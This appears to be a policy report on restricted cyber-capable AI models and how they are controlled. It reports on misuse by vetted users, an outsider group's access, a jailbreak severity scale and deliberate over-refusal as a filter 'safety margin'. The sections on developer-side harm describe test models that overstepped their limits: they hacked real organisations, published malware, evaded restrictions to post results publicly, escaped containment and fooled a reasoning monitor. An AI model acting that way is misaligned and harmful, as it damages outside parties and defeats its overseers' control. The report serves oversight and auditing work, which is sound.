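There appears to be no public, confirmed case of an approved user attacking someone with a restricted cyber model. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the restrictions hold, because the access programs are less than a year old and a developer may miss such misuse or not disclose it.

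A developer can use identity checks to detect a false name or an invented company, and physical security keys to make stolen passwords less useful. But identity checks cannot show that an employee of an approved firm has begun working for a criminal group, or that a real testing firm is attacking a system without its owner's permission.

Monitoring can catch some misuse by approved users, but attackers who gain approval make requests similar to those of honest testers. Anthropic acknowledges that exploit development is part of ordinary security work, and that whether it is legitimate or harmful depends only on who is doing it and with whose authorization. A monitor that checks only the requests lacks this information. A developer could supply some of it by asking testers to register the systems their clients have allowed them to attack, so that the monitor can flag work on any other system.

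False alarms are a further problem. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and a monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious sessions and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions would be malicious. Someone has to review the flagged sessions before the developer cuts anyone off, and a small review team could easily fall behind.

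Data retention lets reviewers look at a series of requests together, which matters because an attacker can divide a job into steps that each seem harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with an AI agent, whose individual actions could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI now monitors the agent's whole sequence of actions, and a developer could monitor customers the same way if it keeps their records for long enough.

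Old records can also reveal failures that everyone missed at the time. In August, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into real systems during a test in January. It later searched about 481 million records of its tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Without the transcripts, Anthropic would probably never have learned of the January incident.

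But security companies have good reason to object to retention, because their requests may describe unpatched flaws in a client's systems. Anthropic has introduced a service, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it says combines zero data retention with misuse detection and lets businesses control how their data is stored and reviewed. The Hacker News compares it with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. Such a service could help a company catch a rogue employee, but it may be less useful if the company itself is misusing the model, because the company would control much of the evidence.

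### Outsiders who gain access

In the best-documented case, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and kept using it for about two weeks, until Bloomberg reported the access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

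Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment but did not confirm it. The evidence is strong, however, because Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The published accounts describe people using a hosted model, not copying its weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. Anthropic could therefore still shut them out.

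A monitor that looks for attacks would have found little in this group's activity. To detect the group, Anthropic would have needed to check the model's users against a list of everyone allowed to use it, including people at Anthropic's vendors.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports this. If each of n people has an independent chance p of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one failure is:

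1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 2,000 people has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 86%. With 200 people it is 18%. A developer can therefore protect a model considerably by giving most customers only its results, as Claude Security does. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached Mythos, but he offered no evidence beyond the forum group's success. In June, US officials were reportedly worried about unauthorized Chinese access, but they have not published evidence of it either.

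Stolen weights would be much worse than a shared account, because Anthropic could not recall them. An intrusion in October tested part of Anthropic's defenses. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty program, which rewards people who report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

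The intrusion came after a major effort to improve security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work starting in April, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. These measures are meant mainly to protect the most valuable systems, which Anthropic says were not affected. Still, internal messages can help an attacker plan a second attempt. OpenAI evidently found Cathedral's skills useful, since it announced in November that it would work with Cathedral to test its own defenses.

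### Bypassed safeguards

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it explained that the model's filters sort cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Extortion software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block |
| Low-risk dual-use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
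| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

The danger of a jailbreak depends on what it unlocks, which can range from harmless help with debugging to exploit development for everyone, which could be very dangerous. CNAS (2026) described the exact severity of the June bypass as contested. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks, according to Quartz (2026).

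The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels, from CJS-0 for "informational" findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four points and adds the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
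- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models a person needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets 0.

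If a jailbreak gave expert-level help with attacks on many kinds of software, took no special skill to use, and was posted on a public forum, it would get the highest score on every point and be rated CJS-4. If a researcher reported it privately instead, its discoverability score would be 0 and its total lower, until someone leaked it or found it independently.

A jailbreak that adds no capability scores CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone knew of the flaw, a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

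The zero rule sensibly focuses on the added danger. But it also favors developers, because the same behavior is rated less serious whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. If several companies each compare themselves with the others' public models, all of them could gradually loosen their safeguards while every jailbreak scores low. Anthropic argued in June that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that defense would count strongly in its favor under a scale it helped to write. An independent assessor should therefore choose the tools used for comparison and also report the total ability that a jailbreak unlocks.

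Adding the scores can also understate the severity of a narrow but disastrous jailbreak, such as one that reveals a single unknown flaw in software that billions of people use. The draft therefore lets an assessor raise the final level, but never lower it.

### The cost of stricter filters

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these extra refusals a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A simple calculation explains why a developer might do this. Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, H the harm from answering a malicious request and V the value of answering a legitimate one. Blocking is the better choice when pH is larger than (1 − p)V, or equivalently when:

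p > V/(V + H)

If the harm (H) is 99 times the value, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance (p) of being malicious, even though almost all the people it refuses at that threshold are honest. Vetting users lowers p, so a developer can accept a request from an approved defender that would be too risky from a stranger. This is the main reason for access tiers. The filters will always annoy people, because a developer cannot measure p or H precisely and has more to fear from a disaster than from a complaint.

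To judge a filter, outsiders need to know how much misuse it misses and how much legitimate work it blocks. Developers have mostly published figures about misuse, such as Anthropic's block rate for the technique that Amazon reported and Astra's refusal rate in jailbreak tests. Neither figure shows how often the safeguards block defenders. Campbell and colleagues measured refusals of legitimate requests, but only in models from 2024. A filter could block 99% of attacks by blocking nearly everything, so developers should publish both rates from the same test.

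### Harm in the developer's own hands

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that the incident affected more outside organizations than OpenAI had first disclosed, including customers of other AI infrastructure services. The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. The models had been connected to the internet by mistake when they were thought to be practicing on a simulation.

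In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Britain's AISI reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 in its own testing. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

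Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, because Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. By September, Anthropic had concluded instead that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

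In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems could be lower. But even a much lower rate could cause many incidents if a company runs such tests thousands of times.

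These failures can also happen in everyday work. OpenAI paused internal use of an unreleased model that got around its restrictions and posted a result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior. The company restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring.

### What the developers changed

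Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now isolate models from the internet by default, state which targets are permitted and monitor each run live. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. But a separate monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the systems as simulated based on that reasoning.

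OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company also paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that models in training now use a stored copy of the web. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

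Speed matters here because Mythos 5's software reached 15 systems within an hour. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes an earlier OpenAI rule that gave staff up to 30 minutes to show that an alert was false before they had to halt the process. The automatic stop is a clear improvement for the cases it covers, but containment is still hard to guarantee. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models found further ways out when it set them to attack the new barriers. It is better for a company to discover this in a supervised exercise, though the next model may find something that these models missed.

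### Whether an unreleased model is safe

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described a growing worry that the companies' strongest models were too dangerous to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how common each view is.

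Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and leaves no public safeguards to bypass. It also reduces the number of people who could let an outsider in. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Someone could still steal the weights, and the model could still cause harm during training, testing or use by staff.

The summer's incidents support what the spokesperson said. Developers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the models were in one respect more dangerous inside the company than in public use. Anthropic found that Fable 5's public filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. The tests were riskier without these safeguards, though the safeguards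 might not stop a stronger model.

An internal-only policy would also deny access to outside defenders and independent researchers. Some of Mills's sources favor a compromise in which companies keep the models in-house but sell products that use them. This would preserve some of the benefit to defenders, but it requires the same internal controls as any other policy. If those controls are inadequate, the safer choice is to delay training the model, or at least giving it tools and network access.

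### What an auditor would need to see

The White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to support independent assessments. An auditor would need different evidence for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Records to examine | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by an approved user | Approvals, refusals, flagged sessions and what reviewers did about them | Have approved testers imitate misuse without warning the monitoring team |
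| Access by an outsider | Every account that used the model, including those of vendors and contractors; access to weights | Attempt an authorized intrusion |
| Bypassed safeguards | All reported jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them | Measure missed misuse and blocked legitimate work together |
| Harm by the model itself | Complete records of training, tests and internal use | Attack the containment, then time the shutdown |

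Tests of a monitor have to be large. If a monitor catches all 100 imitation attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss. The testers should also vary their methods, because 300 versions of one attack would reveal little about how well the monitor catches other kinds.

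Auditors also need to choose the records themselves. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and the company came across the relevant transcripts only while gathering material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Their agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. These are good terms for an investigation, but auditors need continuing access to check a restriction that lasts for years.

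OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. An auditor could check each claim in the documentation against the records. OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

Finally, auditors should state what they could not test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends the same for model evaluations, because a safe test cannot fully reproduce a real crisis. An auditor who examined only customer accounts, for example, should not certify that contractors or the company's own AI agents are under control.
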